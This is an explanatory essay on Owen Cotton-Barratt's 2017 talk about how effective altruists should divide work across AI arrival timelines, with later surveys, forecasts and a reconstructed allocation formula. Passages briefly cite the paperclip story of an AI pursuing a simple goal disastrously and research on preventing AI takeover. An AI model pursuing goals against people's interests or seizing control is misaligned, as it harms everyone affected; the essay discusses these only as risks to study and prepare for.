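# Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2017 talk "What Does (and Doesn't) AI Mean for Effective Altruism?"

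## The talk, its question and its assumptions

*What Does (and Doesn't) AI Mean for Effective Altruism?* is a talk of about 26 minutes by Owen Cotton-Barratt (2017), then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, he asks what effective altruists should do if advanced AI may transform the world within decades. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. By 2017, many of its members thought AI was a very big deal, and a caricature of their position was that anyone who believed this should quit their job and work on AI. Cotton-Barratt finds the belief plausible but thinks this conclusion doesn't follow from it. He proposes that the community spread its effort over several possible arrival times for advanced AI, with each member choosing their part based on what others could do.

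Taken literally, the caricature would have required many effective altruists to leave their jobs. Slate Star Codex's *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017* (2017), an eyewitness account of that summer's conference, describes analysts from the charity evaluator GiveWell who had moved $260 million to the organisations they rated most effective, most of which fought malaria and parasitic infections. Other people there worked on meat substitutes or coached students on their careers.

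Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as radically as any earlier technology. AI safety is the technical and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe. A timeline is an estimate of how long until transformative AI exists. Cotton-Barratt sorts timelines into four horizons, counted from 2017: imminent (up to 10 years), this generation (10 to 25), next generation (25 to 60) and distant (more than 60).

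Cotton-Barratt came to these questions from pure mathematics. In a podcast interview, he recalled that he was finishing an Oxford doctorate in geometric group theory when he began talking to people at the Future of Humanity Institute, who studied questions that affect where civilisation is heading (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance*). He realised he had been choosing research topics because they fascinated him, and could also choose them because somebody needed the answers. He now works as a research consultant. The 2026 articles listed on Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt* page deal largely with AI tools that might help people reason and coordinate.

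### Date, venue and theme

The transcript doesn't name a venue, but the talk was probably given at EA Global: San Francisco in August 2017. EA Global is the effective altruism movement's main conference series. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* (2017) describes the events as two or three days of talks, workshops and networking for several hundred to over a thousand people. The organisers had announced the San Francisco event for 11 to 13 August in *Save the date for EA Global Boston and San Francisco*. The talk appears twice on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, under 11 and 12 August 2017. The earlier entry belongs to a batch of more than two dozen conference talks that includes the philosopher William MacAskill's keynote from the San Francisco event (MacAskill, 2017).

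Every talk in the batch has the same timestamp, 8:19 UTC on 11 August. That is the middle of the night in California, so it cannot be when anyone spoke, and the entries narrow the date only to the conference weekend. A University of Virginia library record of the video, Cotton-Barratt (2017), *What does (and doesn't) AI mean for effective altruism?*, gives 22 August as the publication date, which is consistent with a talk that weekend. Cotton-Barratt may have given the talk again. A video site that carries a talk by the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2017), *The AI revolution and international politics*, also lists a slightly longer recording of Cotton-Barratt labelled EAGxBerlin 2017, a smaller conference that the Berlin organisers had planned for October.

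The best evidence for San Francisco is his remark on stage that he was "really happy about the theme of this event", because he had spent two or three years studying portfolios and action under uncertainty. The San Francisco theme was "Doing Good Together", which the editors of the EA Newsletter (2017) explained a month later as a "portfolio approach". They thought that while the community was small and had little money, it made sense for each member to ask "how can I do the most good?" Now that it had thousands of members, they wanted people to ask how the community as a whole could do the most good, and to judge individual choices by what they added to the total. This meant more specialising, more risk-taking and more attention to comparative advantage. A person's comparative advantage is what they should do given what others could do instead, which need not be what they do best. *CEA update,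 November 2017* (2017), from the Centre for Effective Altruism, described the theme as one of the ways the organisers hoped to shape the community's norms.

AI suits this theme because the individual question and the collective one can have different answers. Suppose a thousand people each conclude that AI is the most important problem. If they all act on that conclusion alone, they compete for the same few posts and run into diminishing returns, where each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. As a group, they would have to decide how many of them should work on AI, and on which parts of it.

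### Four claims that Cotton-Barratt takes as given

Near the start of the talk he lists the ideas that lead people to take AI so seriously:

- Morally, the biggest effects of what people do today, perhaps overwhelmingly so, are the effects on the long-term future.
- AI might be the most radically transformative technology that anyone has ever developed.
- People may be able to influence how it develops, which would give them a major lever over the future.
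- AI of this kind could plausibly arrive in the next few decades.

He calls these claims "pretty plausible" but does not argue for them. He assumes they are true for the rest of the talk and examines what follows, so his conclusions are all conditional. The talk does not try to persuade people who believe that AI will never amount to much, but listeners who disagree with the assumptions can still use it to understand how other members of the community think.

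The claim about the long-term future is what makes the stakes so large. Without it, AI would have to be compared with malaria on effects within a lifetime or so. The claim about transformation gives a reason to focus on AI rather than on other things that might shape that future. The claim about influence is needed because nobody has a reason to work on an event they cannot affect, however important it is. The argument depends less on the claim about decades than it seems to, because Cotton-Barratt also plans for AI that is more than sixty years away. That claim is mainly a reason to consider the nearer horizons as well. It was also a common view at these conferences. At EA Global in Boston that June, Dafoe had said that superhuman AI in strategically relevant domains was likely within several decades, and that some experts expected it within two.

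Each of the three claims about AI is qualified with "might", "may" or "plausibly", which makes it easier to accept but limits what anyone can conclude from it. A reader who gave each of the four assumptions an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four are true at about 41 per cent. They are probably not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it shows that four assumptions can each be likely while the combination is not. Cotton-Barratt seems aware of this. Towards the end he says that each claim is pretty likely to be true, but that the community should not assume all of them are, and that some people, he does not say how many, might work on the possibility that one is false.

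The talk drew little written response. Nobody commented on the Forum transcript, though only one talk in the August batch received any comments. Slate Star Codex does not mention it. Wiblin and Harris included it in the further reading for their 2018 interview. One attendee discussed the conference's AI speakers in general in *Two different events two different perspectives on artificial intelligence risks*. The attendee found their division of the issues into short-term and long-term ones "extremely helpful", but did not share their focus on human-level AI, which seemed nowhere near.

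### Garfinkel's challenge

The strongest case against assumptions of this sort came a year later, from within effective altruism. Ben Garfinkel's *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018) does not mention Cotton-Barratt, but it criticizes nearly the same argument: the future matters most, technology will make it very different, and AI stands out among technologies, so working on AI is a good way to influence the future. Garfinkel accepts the premises but argues that the conclusion does not follow from them.

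A technology can transform the world without giving any individual a way to influence how it does so. Garfinkel asks what someone early in the history of electricity, steel or the wheel could have done that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. Similarly, it is hard to think of much that an Englishman in 1780 could have tried in order to make industrialisation go well for people today. Garfinkel says that leverage is what counts. Cotton-Barratt uses that word for how much a year of someone's work would change the outcome if a given horizon turned out to be the true one. Garfinkel also requires that the outcome could go either way, that it would then stay settled far into the future, and that people could tell beforehand which way is good.

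This objection leaves Cotton-Barratt's logic intact, because he lists influence as a separate assumption. But it does show that the rest of his argument depends on that assumption, and that the assumption has two parts, since people might well steer the development of AI over the next ten years without affecting the year 2500.

Garfinkel then looks at three more specific ways that work on AI could have lasting effects. One is instability. Countries could compete over AI, the balance of power could shift, new weapons could favour attack or make accidental escalation more likely, and great powers could end up at war. He thinks this is plausible but badly under-researched, so nobody knows how worried to be. He adds that a mid-sized war might not be enough to matter to someone who cares mainly about the very long run, though he admits this thought is callous.

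Another possibility is lock-in, where an early decision about the design or governance of AI fixes things for centuries, as the US Constitution arguably did. Garfinkel replied that history has few cases of this, with the major religions the best examples, and that hardly anybody could have predicted which choices would turn out well. He did not expect any irreversible decision about AI soon.

Garfinkel spends longest on accidents. In the standard story, which he traces mainly to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else. Its designers give it a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and it pursues that goal with disastrous results for everyone. Garfinkel doubts the sudden jump. He also points out that the story gets the order of events backwards, because machine-learning researchers specify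 a goal or some form of feedback first, and the system becomes capable as it trains. He doesn't see why human preferences should be uniquely hard to convey, since machines had already learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, which nobody can spell out precisely either. Most of this literature predated the rise of deep learning, and few sceptics had answered it in writing.

Some of his worries are about community epistemics, or how well a group forms, explains and shares its beliefs. AI is fun to talk about, and interest in it had become part of the movement's culture. He told his audience to watch for "justification drift", where enthusiasm stays the same while the reasons for it change, and admitted that his own emphasis had moved from accidents to instability.

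Even so, Garfinkel supported work on AI. He knew of no cause with a decisive case for improving the long-term future. He also guessed that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind, so he thought a plausible route to impact was enough to put this work ahead of most alternatives.

### What has changed since

Written criticism is no longer scarce. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue at length against treating AI as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In a fuller statement of their position, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Because leading critics of the superintelligence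 picture now say this, Cotton-Barratt's claims about transformation and a timescale of decades look much safer than they did in 2017.

Unlike many AI companies, they think the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capability, will determine how fast society is transformed. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so the useful question is how to make trials faster without making them unsafe. They criticise both those who think superintelligence will remove such obstacles and those who treat existing institutions as fixed. The essay announces a new research organisation, so it presents a programme more than a set of findings, and its evidence is limited. In an early test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced, which is evidence against AI taking over AI research today but doesn't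 settle whether it could next year.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a timeline predicts when the technology will arrive, and the transformation comes later, as hospitals, courts and regulators absorb it at their own speed. People would have more time to influence the outcome, and much of their influence would come from outside AI development. Cotton-Barratt raised but did not answer the question of how much of the influence over the future would come only after someone had built the technology. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences, of which alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is only one part. They regard society's resilience as the most neglected part. In 2018 Garfinkel appealed to the neglect of the whole field, but that case now has to be made separately for each kind of work.

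His doubts about accidents have held up only in part. Chatbots now handle loosely worded requests that nobody could have written down as a formal goal, so the literal paperclip story seems less plausible, much as he expected. Getting a system that understands a request to act on it faithfully in every situation is a separate engineering problem, which remains unsolved. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is closer to Garfinkel's picture than to Bostrom's, in which a single system suddenly jumps ahead. But they also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, the most likely source of such a jump.

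The doubt about 1780 still applies. Someone who changed how a company trains its models can point to the change but not to its effects two centuries later, and Garfinkel warned that such feedback would be slow. His scepticism about lock-in, though, always depended on timing. He granted that people might one day hand over so much control to machines that they could not take it back. If that took a thousand years, he said, he was not optimistic that work done today would have much influence on how it went. This argument is weaker if the handover might happen sooner.

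## Four possible arrival times and what each calls for

Cotton-Barratt says that technology is hard to predict, so people should be uncertain about when AI might arrive. Strictly speaking, he says, they should spread their probability over every year in a smooth curve. He uses four scenarios instead because they are easier to discuss and picture. Anyone can ask what they would do if AI were about fifteen years away, whereas a curve doesn't suggest any particular action.

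The horizons get wider as they get more distant. In Cotton-Barratt's *AMA* (2020), an online question-and-answer session, a reader quoted typical values from his slide of about 5, 15, 40 and 100 years. Each is roughly two and a half to three times the one before. This spacing makes sense for planning, because five extra years double the time available to someone who expected AI in five, but hardly matter to someone who expected it in a hundred. The exact boundaries are arbitrary. AI arriving in 2026 and AI arriving in 2028 fall into different horizons, although they call for nearly the same preparation. Cotton-Barratt calls the scenarios cartoons and expects the strategies for them to overlap.

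| Horizon | Years from 2017 | Calendar years | What people can still do | What is too late or too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent | 0–10 | 2017–2027 | Help those who can already affect the outcome | Too late to take a degree and a doctorate and then start research |
| This generation | 10–25 | 2027–2042 | Build careers, networks, institutions and academic fields | Too late for institutions that need several generations to mature |
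| Next generation | 25–60 | 2042–2077 | Lay sound foundations for technical work and governance | Too early to say in detail what the world will need |
| Distant | Over 60 | After 2077 | Build broad institutions and prepare for other great changes | Too early to predict the relevant problems |

Cotton-Barratt says outright what is too late only for imminent AI. The other entries in the last column follow from the reasons he gives.

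### What each horizon leaves time for

If AI is imminent, people can already make educated guesses about who the important actors will be, but they have no time for long preparation. A student who began a three-year degree in 2017 and went straight on to a four-year doctorate would have finished in 2024, two years after the horizon's typical date of 2022 and three years before it ends. The useful work therefore falls to people who are already well placed, or who can ask those with influence whether they need help. Cotton-Barratt thinks many people may have no meaningful way to engage with this scenario, even if they give it some chance of being true.

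With 10 to 25 years, the same student has time to become an established researcher. People can learn a subject, get to know others in it and found institutions. They can also start an academic field by posing questions and getting other researchers interested in them. It also makes sense to persuade people who have no influence yet but might later.

By the 2040s or later, many of the people who led the important fields in 2017 will have retired, and the basic assumptions of those fields may have changed several times. Cotton-Barratt concludes that for this horizon it matters more to build things right than to build them quickly. He has in mind technical foundations for making systems that do what people actually want, and foundations for governance, including who should develop AI and who should end up controlling what it produces.

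If AI takes more than sixty years to arrive, he expects that something else will probably have transformed society first. He would put more resources into those other possible transitions, and into broad institutions that help future people deal with whatever they face. He suggests that effective altruism might become such an institution if it gives people the tools to work out what is true and the motivation to act on it. He gives this advice for the two longer horizons because he thinks people in the future will see the concrete problems more clearly, while people today are better placed to start things that grow over time.

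The advice for the distant horizon has the least support. Cotton-Barratt gives no example of an institution founded for such a general purpose that still served it generations later. Garfinkel's question about what an Englishman could usefully have done in 1780 is also hardest to answer for this horizon.

In all four rows, the time that work takes to produce results must fit the time left. A doctorate begun five years before AI arrives will probably finish too late to help. A safety technique for the systems of 2017 would probably be useless by 2080. Academic fields and institutions are slow to build but can stay useful for decades, so they suit the longer horizons.

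### The survey Cotton-Barratt showed

To illustrate the uncertainty, Cotton-Barratt showed a graph with faint lines for the estimates of individual machine-learning researchers and a bold red line, which he described as their median. The graph probably came from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017). That paper had appeared in May, three of its authors worked at his institute, and its main figure has the same layout. However, the bold line in the paper is the mean of the individual curves, so he may have misspoken.

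Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 per cent) replied in May and June 2016. Most answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each set of points and averaged the results. The average gave a 10 per cent chance within nine years (by about 2025) and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years (by about 2061). In Cotton-Barratt's terms, that is about a one in ten chance of imminent AI, with the 50 per cent point in the next-generation horizon. The spread supports his remark that most reasonable people he knows give every horizon at least some probability.

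The 45-year figure is only a rough estimate. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents a logically similar question, about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the halfway point moved to 122 years, from the next generation to the distant future. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. The halfway point for automating AI researchers' jobs was between 80 and 124 years away, depending on the respondents' region.

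### Surveys and forecasts since then

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 2,778 researchers nearly identical questions. Together, they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. That date had been 2060 in the 2022 survey, almost unchanged from 2016, so it moved 13 years earlier in a single year.

More recent surveys tend to ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. The newest comparable results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human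 labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting world events, gave the same 80 per cent chance and a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it moves the experts' halfway point to roughly 2057 and gives about a one in four chance of AGI by 2042, the end of the this-generation horizon. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions. The 2057 date is close to the 2061 implied by Cotton-Barratt's graph, although a different group answered a somewhat easier question.

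The same panel also estimated AI's impact on society by 2040, giving on average a 24 per cent chance that it would be comparable to agriculture's and an 11 per cent chance that it would be comparable to that of the rise of humans. The combined 35 per cent chance of something close to transformative AI by 2040 is higher than the roughly 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 implied by their answers about dates. Some experts may think AI could transform society without meeting the strict definition of AGI, or the wording may have shifted their answers, as it did in 2016.

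*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists further reasons for caution. People who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to become AI researchers, and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, so there is no way to check how reliable an expert's estimate of 50 per cent is.

Experts do have a track record on nearer events. The writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did (Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached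 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that it did so in September 2026.

Eighteen months is a short time over which to test forecasts, and Todd mostly scored forecasts of benchmarks and revenue, which are easier to measure than general ability. But the mathematics forecast was wrong by almost three decades, and it came from the same sort of experts who now put AGI around 2050. This is a good reason to shift some probability to earlier dates.

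People who lead or closely follow AI development give much earlier dates:

- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave the minimal kind a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it.
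- Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.
- The forecasters at the AI Futures Project all think an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

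The AI Futures forecast changed quickly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had given median dates between November 2027 and January 2030 for an easier milestone, an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. Lifland gave a one-in-ten chance that even this would come after October 2070. They changed their minds because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

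The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that, by the end of 2027, AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's estimate is evidence only about automating AI research. Getting from there to expert ability in every field might depend on collecting data outside AI research, and METR did not study that step. This seems right, so someone could accept the AI Futures forecast about researchers and still expect broader abilities to take much longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects many other people's revised forecasts from the same weeks and includes a section on sceptics.

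### Which horizon the world is in

The imminent horizon ends in August 2027, ten years after the talk. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had already arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

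The answer depends partly on whether one considers what AI can do or how much society has changed. The open problem that AI solved in September 2026 was one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. So in mathematics, at least, AI was doing top-level work within ten years of the talk.

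The economy has changed far less. At the end of 2025, AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks, while most forecasters had expected 4 per cent. Todd, who reports these figures, thinks most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now.

AI has changed society too little so far to count as transformative. It could still become transformative before August 2027, but such a radical change would have to happen within eight months. The this-generation horizon, from 2027 to 2042, now looks most likely. Legg's estimates would put full AGI in the first half of that period, and the experts' forecasting record in mathematics suggests that their dates are too late. The next-generation horizon is still a serious possibility, especially if Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions will determine how quickly AI changes society.

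Plans made in December 2026 depend on the time left from now, not from 2017. In 2017, AI arriving in 2030 was a this-generation scenario, with enough time to build a career or a field. It is now an imminent scenario, and a student starting a first degree would probably be too late.

### The Research Scholars Programme

By 2020, Cotton-Barratt was running the Research Scholars Programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, which gave junior researchers two years to explore a subject or study one in depth. When Misha Yagudin asked in Cotton-Barratt's Q&A that September which of the four timelines the programme was meant for, Cotton-Barratt said it was aimed mostly at the next generation, with this generation as "a significant secondary target".

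That fits his expectation that the programme would do most of its good through the scholars' influence on other people and organisations. Asked what great success would look like after ten years, he described a stream of major new projects led by scholars who had used their time to think seriously about what was possible. Work of this kind takes a long time to produce results. A scholar who joined in 2020 and left in 2022 would have 35 years before AI arrived in 2057, enough to found an organisation and train people who went on to found others. If AI arrived in 2032, the scholar would have ten years, which might be enough for one good project. If it arrived in 2028, most of the value would have to come from what the scholars did themselves in their first few jobs.

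A much earlier arrival would therefore have favoured a different programme, perhaps with shorter posts for people who already had the technical skills, and closer ties to the companies building AI. But it would not show that Cotton-Barratt chose badly in 2020, because the survey he had probably shown in 2017 gave a 50% chance of arrival by around 2061, and one programme did not have to cover every horizon. The scholars' training would still have been worthwhile, because he wanted more people who were good at working out what to do among "innumerable possibilities", and that skill is useful whenever AI arrives.

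## How to divide effort between the arrival times

If any of the four horizons might be the true one, and each calls for different work, the community needs a rule for dividing its effort. Cotton-Barratt considers four rules. He rejects the first two, sees some truth in the third and settles on the fourth, the portfolio approach. Under this approach, each person helps bring the community's actual division of effort closer to the best one.

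### Three simpler rules

Cotton-Barratt thinks it is a bad strategy to ignore timelines and do whatever seems good on all of them, because some of the best opportunities come to mind only when people picture a concrete case. For example, someone who imagines AI arriving in five years may think of asking the people closest to its development whether they need help, which probably wouldn't occur to someone preparing for AI "at some point in the future." He does recommend some work that helps on every timeline, such as improving community epistemics, but thinks people who look only for such work will miss too much.

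Planning only for the most likely horizon ignores leverage. A year of work on a horizon with a 20 per cent chance is worth more than a year on one with a 35 per cent chance if work on the less likely horizon would do twice as much good should it occur. Leverage also differs between people, especially for imminent AI. And the most likely horizon may not be very likely. In his essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord divided a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project into US presidential terms. The forecast implied a 28 per cent chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later still. On those figures, anyone who planned only for the next term would have a 65 per cent chance of preparing for the wrong period.

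The third rule is to multiply each horizon's probability by one's leverage over it and work on the horizon with the highest product. Cotton-Barratt thinks this would work in theory if everyone did the analysis properly and repeated it as other people acted. In practice, leverage falls as people take the best opportunities, so a group that does the calculation only once will crowd into a single horizon. Even one person may have a good opportunity on a short timeline and several others on long ones, and he had met people in this position.

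### The portfolio rule as a formula

For a portfolio, Cotton-Barratt wants the community to discuss the probability of each horizon, its leverage over each, and how quickly the returns to work on each diminish. He gives no formula, so the one below is a reconstruction. Let p be the probability of a horizon, L its leverage and x its share of the community's total effort. Assume that returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of the effort on a horizon adds the same amount of value. The community should then choose the shares that maximise

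p₁L₁ ln(x₁) + p₂L₂ ln(x₂) + p₃L₃ ln(x₃) + p₄L₄ ln(x₄)

where the four shares add up to 1. A little extra effort on a horizon adds value at the rate pL/x. At the best spread this rate is the same for all four horizons, because otherwise the community could gain by moving someone from a horizon with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. Each share is therefore proportional to pL:

x₁ = p₁L₁ / (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + p₄L₄)

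and likewise for the others. This also shows why the third rule works in theory. The effect of one more year of work corresponds to L/x, which falls as people join. If each newcomer picks the horizon where p × L/x is currently highest, the community moves towards the best spread without anyone planning it.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave the reason for using logarithms. When people have very little idea how hard a problem is, it might take 10, 100 or 1,000 years of work. Going from 10 years of work to 100 then adds about as much to the chance of success as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step takes ten times as much work. He warned that his results depended heavily on this assumption.

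The table applies the formula to invented numbers. Leverage stays the same in both cases, and only the forecast changes.

| Horizon | Leverage | Probability, first forecast | Share of effort | Probability, second forecast | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent | 1 | 20% | 14% | 60% | 47% |
| This generation | 2 | 35% | 49% | 25% | 39% |
| Next generation | 1.5 | 30% | 32% | 10% | 12% |
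| Distant | 0.5 | 15% | 5% | 5% | 2% |

With the first forecast, the products of probability and leverage are 0.20, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.075, which add up to 1.425. This generation's share is 0.70 divided by 1.425, or 49 per cent. With the second forecast, imminent AI gets more than three times as much effort as with the first. People who follow the same rule will therefore make very different plans in different years, so a new plan doesn't necessarily mean they have changed their method.

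Spreading effort across the horizons is worthwhile only because returns diminish. If the thousandth person on a horizon achieved as much as the first, the community should put all its effort into the horizon with the highest product, which would be this generation under the first forecast and imminent AI under the second.

The formula gives every horizon some effort because the logarithm of x falls without limit as x approaches zero, which makes complete neglect of any horizon infinitely bad in the model. In reality, other people may already be doing some of the work. Suppose outsiders' effort on each horizon equals a tenth of the community's total effort. Under the first forecast, the best shares are then about 9, 57 and 33 per cent for the three nearer horizons and zero for distant AI. So the formula alone can't determine whether anyone in the community should prepare for AI after 2077,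 because that depends on what others are doing.

### Estimating leverage

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt had tried to put numbers into a similar model, which compared safety work aimed at AI within 20 years with work aimed at AI 20 to 70 years away. He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that present work on it would be 1.5 times as relevant because people can see the near future more clearly, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so a little extra work on early AI looked about three times as valuable as the same amount on later AI.

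He then made the opposite assumption about growth, that work done today attracts more work and the field keeps growing exponentially until AI arrives. In that case, the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median answer was that the later problem had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work on later AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and tentatively concluded that early AI deserved more attention than it was getting.

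His colleagues' estimates of how much more work the later problem would receive varied widely, though, from 1.4 times to 30 times. Putting 1.4 into the first model makes later AI the better target by about two to one, while 30 makes early AI better by about ten to one.

Such disagreement matters little unless it is large. Suppose that, in the first case in the table, the true leverage over imminent AI is 2 instead of 1. Its best share would then be 25 per cent, and a community that stuck to 14 per cent would lose as much value as if it had wasted about 4 per cent of its total effort. If the true leverage were 10, the loss would be like wasting about 46 per cent. Rough guesses are therefore good enough when they are within a factor of two or so, but the 2015 estimates weren't that close. Cotton-Barratt suggested that people might reduce their disagreement with little effort by comparing their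 reasons, since few had thought about these quantities before.

Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, they might not carry out the plan. The Global Priorities Institute's *Seminar Schedule Archive (2017)* (2017) summarises a seminar Cotton-Barratt gave on a related puzzle three months after the talk. If two donors agree on the best use of money but disagree on the second best, each would prefer the other to pay for the best one. Similarly, two people who both think imminent AI needs more work might each leave that work to the other and return to the arrival time they favour.

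### Whether early AI deserves extra weight

In the 2018 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Cotton-Barratt said that preparing for AI that might arrive soon should get more effort than its probability alone implies. Only people working now can help if it comes soon, whereas a larger and better-informed community will be able to prepare for AI that comes later. He thought this argument applied to probabilities as low as about 1 per cent, perhaps a little lower, but not to a one-in-a-million chance.

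Ord, then Cotton-Barratt's colleague, largely favored the opposite approach in a 2014 essay on the timing of such work. He argued that people see distant risks poorly, so specific research done now could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. It might address the wrong risk, or someone else might have done it anyway. Work that changes a movement's direction or helps it grow is worth more when done early, and Ord suggested that an hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. But recruitment takes years to produce results, so this advice suits scenarios in which the risk is decades away. In a postscript, Ord credited Cotton-Barratt with a reason to do some specific research sooner, which was to hedge against the risk arriving early.

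Another reason to prioritise preparing for early AI is that it leaves more room to change plans. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people who prepare for early AI can switch to longer-term work if it doesn't arrive, while those who prepared for a late arrival may have no time to switch. Community building is an exception, because nobody can do a decade of it in the final year.

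Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on which Cotton-Barratt commented in draft, argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, a consideration the earlier models left out. Its two authors each estimated how good the future would be, assuming no takeover, if AI fully automated AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both gave 2035 the highest value. They thought a very fast transition would make it easier for a few people to seize power, while a late one would give authoritarian governments more influence. To be equally valuable, work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce the risk of takeover by 29 or 54 per cent more than work aimed at 2035, depending on which author's estimates are used.

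They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well clear that bar, but donors may not, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well. For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, they favour timelines of more than ten years. They admit they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day, so their percentages deserve little trust. Their more useful result is that leverage depends on the kind of work as well as the date, so a single value of L for each horizon is too simple.

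The formula also assumes that a project helps on only one horizon. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), however, argues that a research programme that would take people decades could still help on a short timeline if capable AI systems finish it, and that even an incomplete programme could guide those systems. This depends on people being able to direct such systems well, but it makes some long-term research more promising than its schedule alone would suggest.

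In a 2026 essay, Ord says he thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for early AI, but that people who already work on AI risk may have moved from hedging against it to betting on it. He gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, which is roughly the time a book needs to have an effect. On that estimate, the risk of finishing too late lowers a book's expected value by only a fifth.

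The case for giving early AI extra weight has probably weakened since 2015, because many more people now prepare for early AI, but it hasn't disappeared. If the later problem will receive three times as much work as the early one, rather than ten, then in the first 2015 model extra work on early AI is still 4.5 times as valuable as extra work on the later problem, if both are equally likely. That figure covers only the direct value of the work and applies only to people who can do something useful in time.

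### Main scenarios and false alarms

Cotton-Barratt adds two working rules for individual projects. First, the people running a project should usually have a main scenario in mind, which forces them to be specific and to check that their work is needed in at least one plausible scenario. Second, they should check that the project wouldn't do harm in the other scenarios. Every project takes time away from preparing for other scenarios, but some would also make those scenarios go worse.

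Cotton-Barratt gives the example of telling everyone to panic because AI will definitely arrive in five years. He thinks this would be a terrible idea, and doubts that it would be right even if the date were correct. If AI takes 25 years, people who hear a warning in year 15 will remember the first one and stop listening. The danger comes from the word "definitely". Someone who gives AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving within five years should expect that it probably won't.

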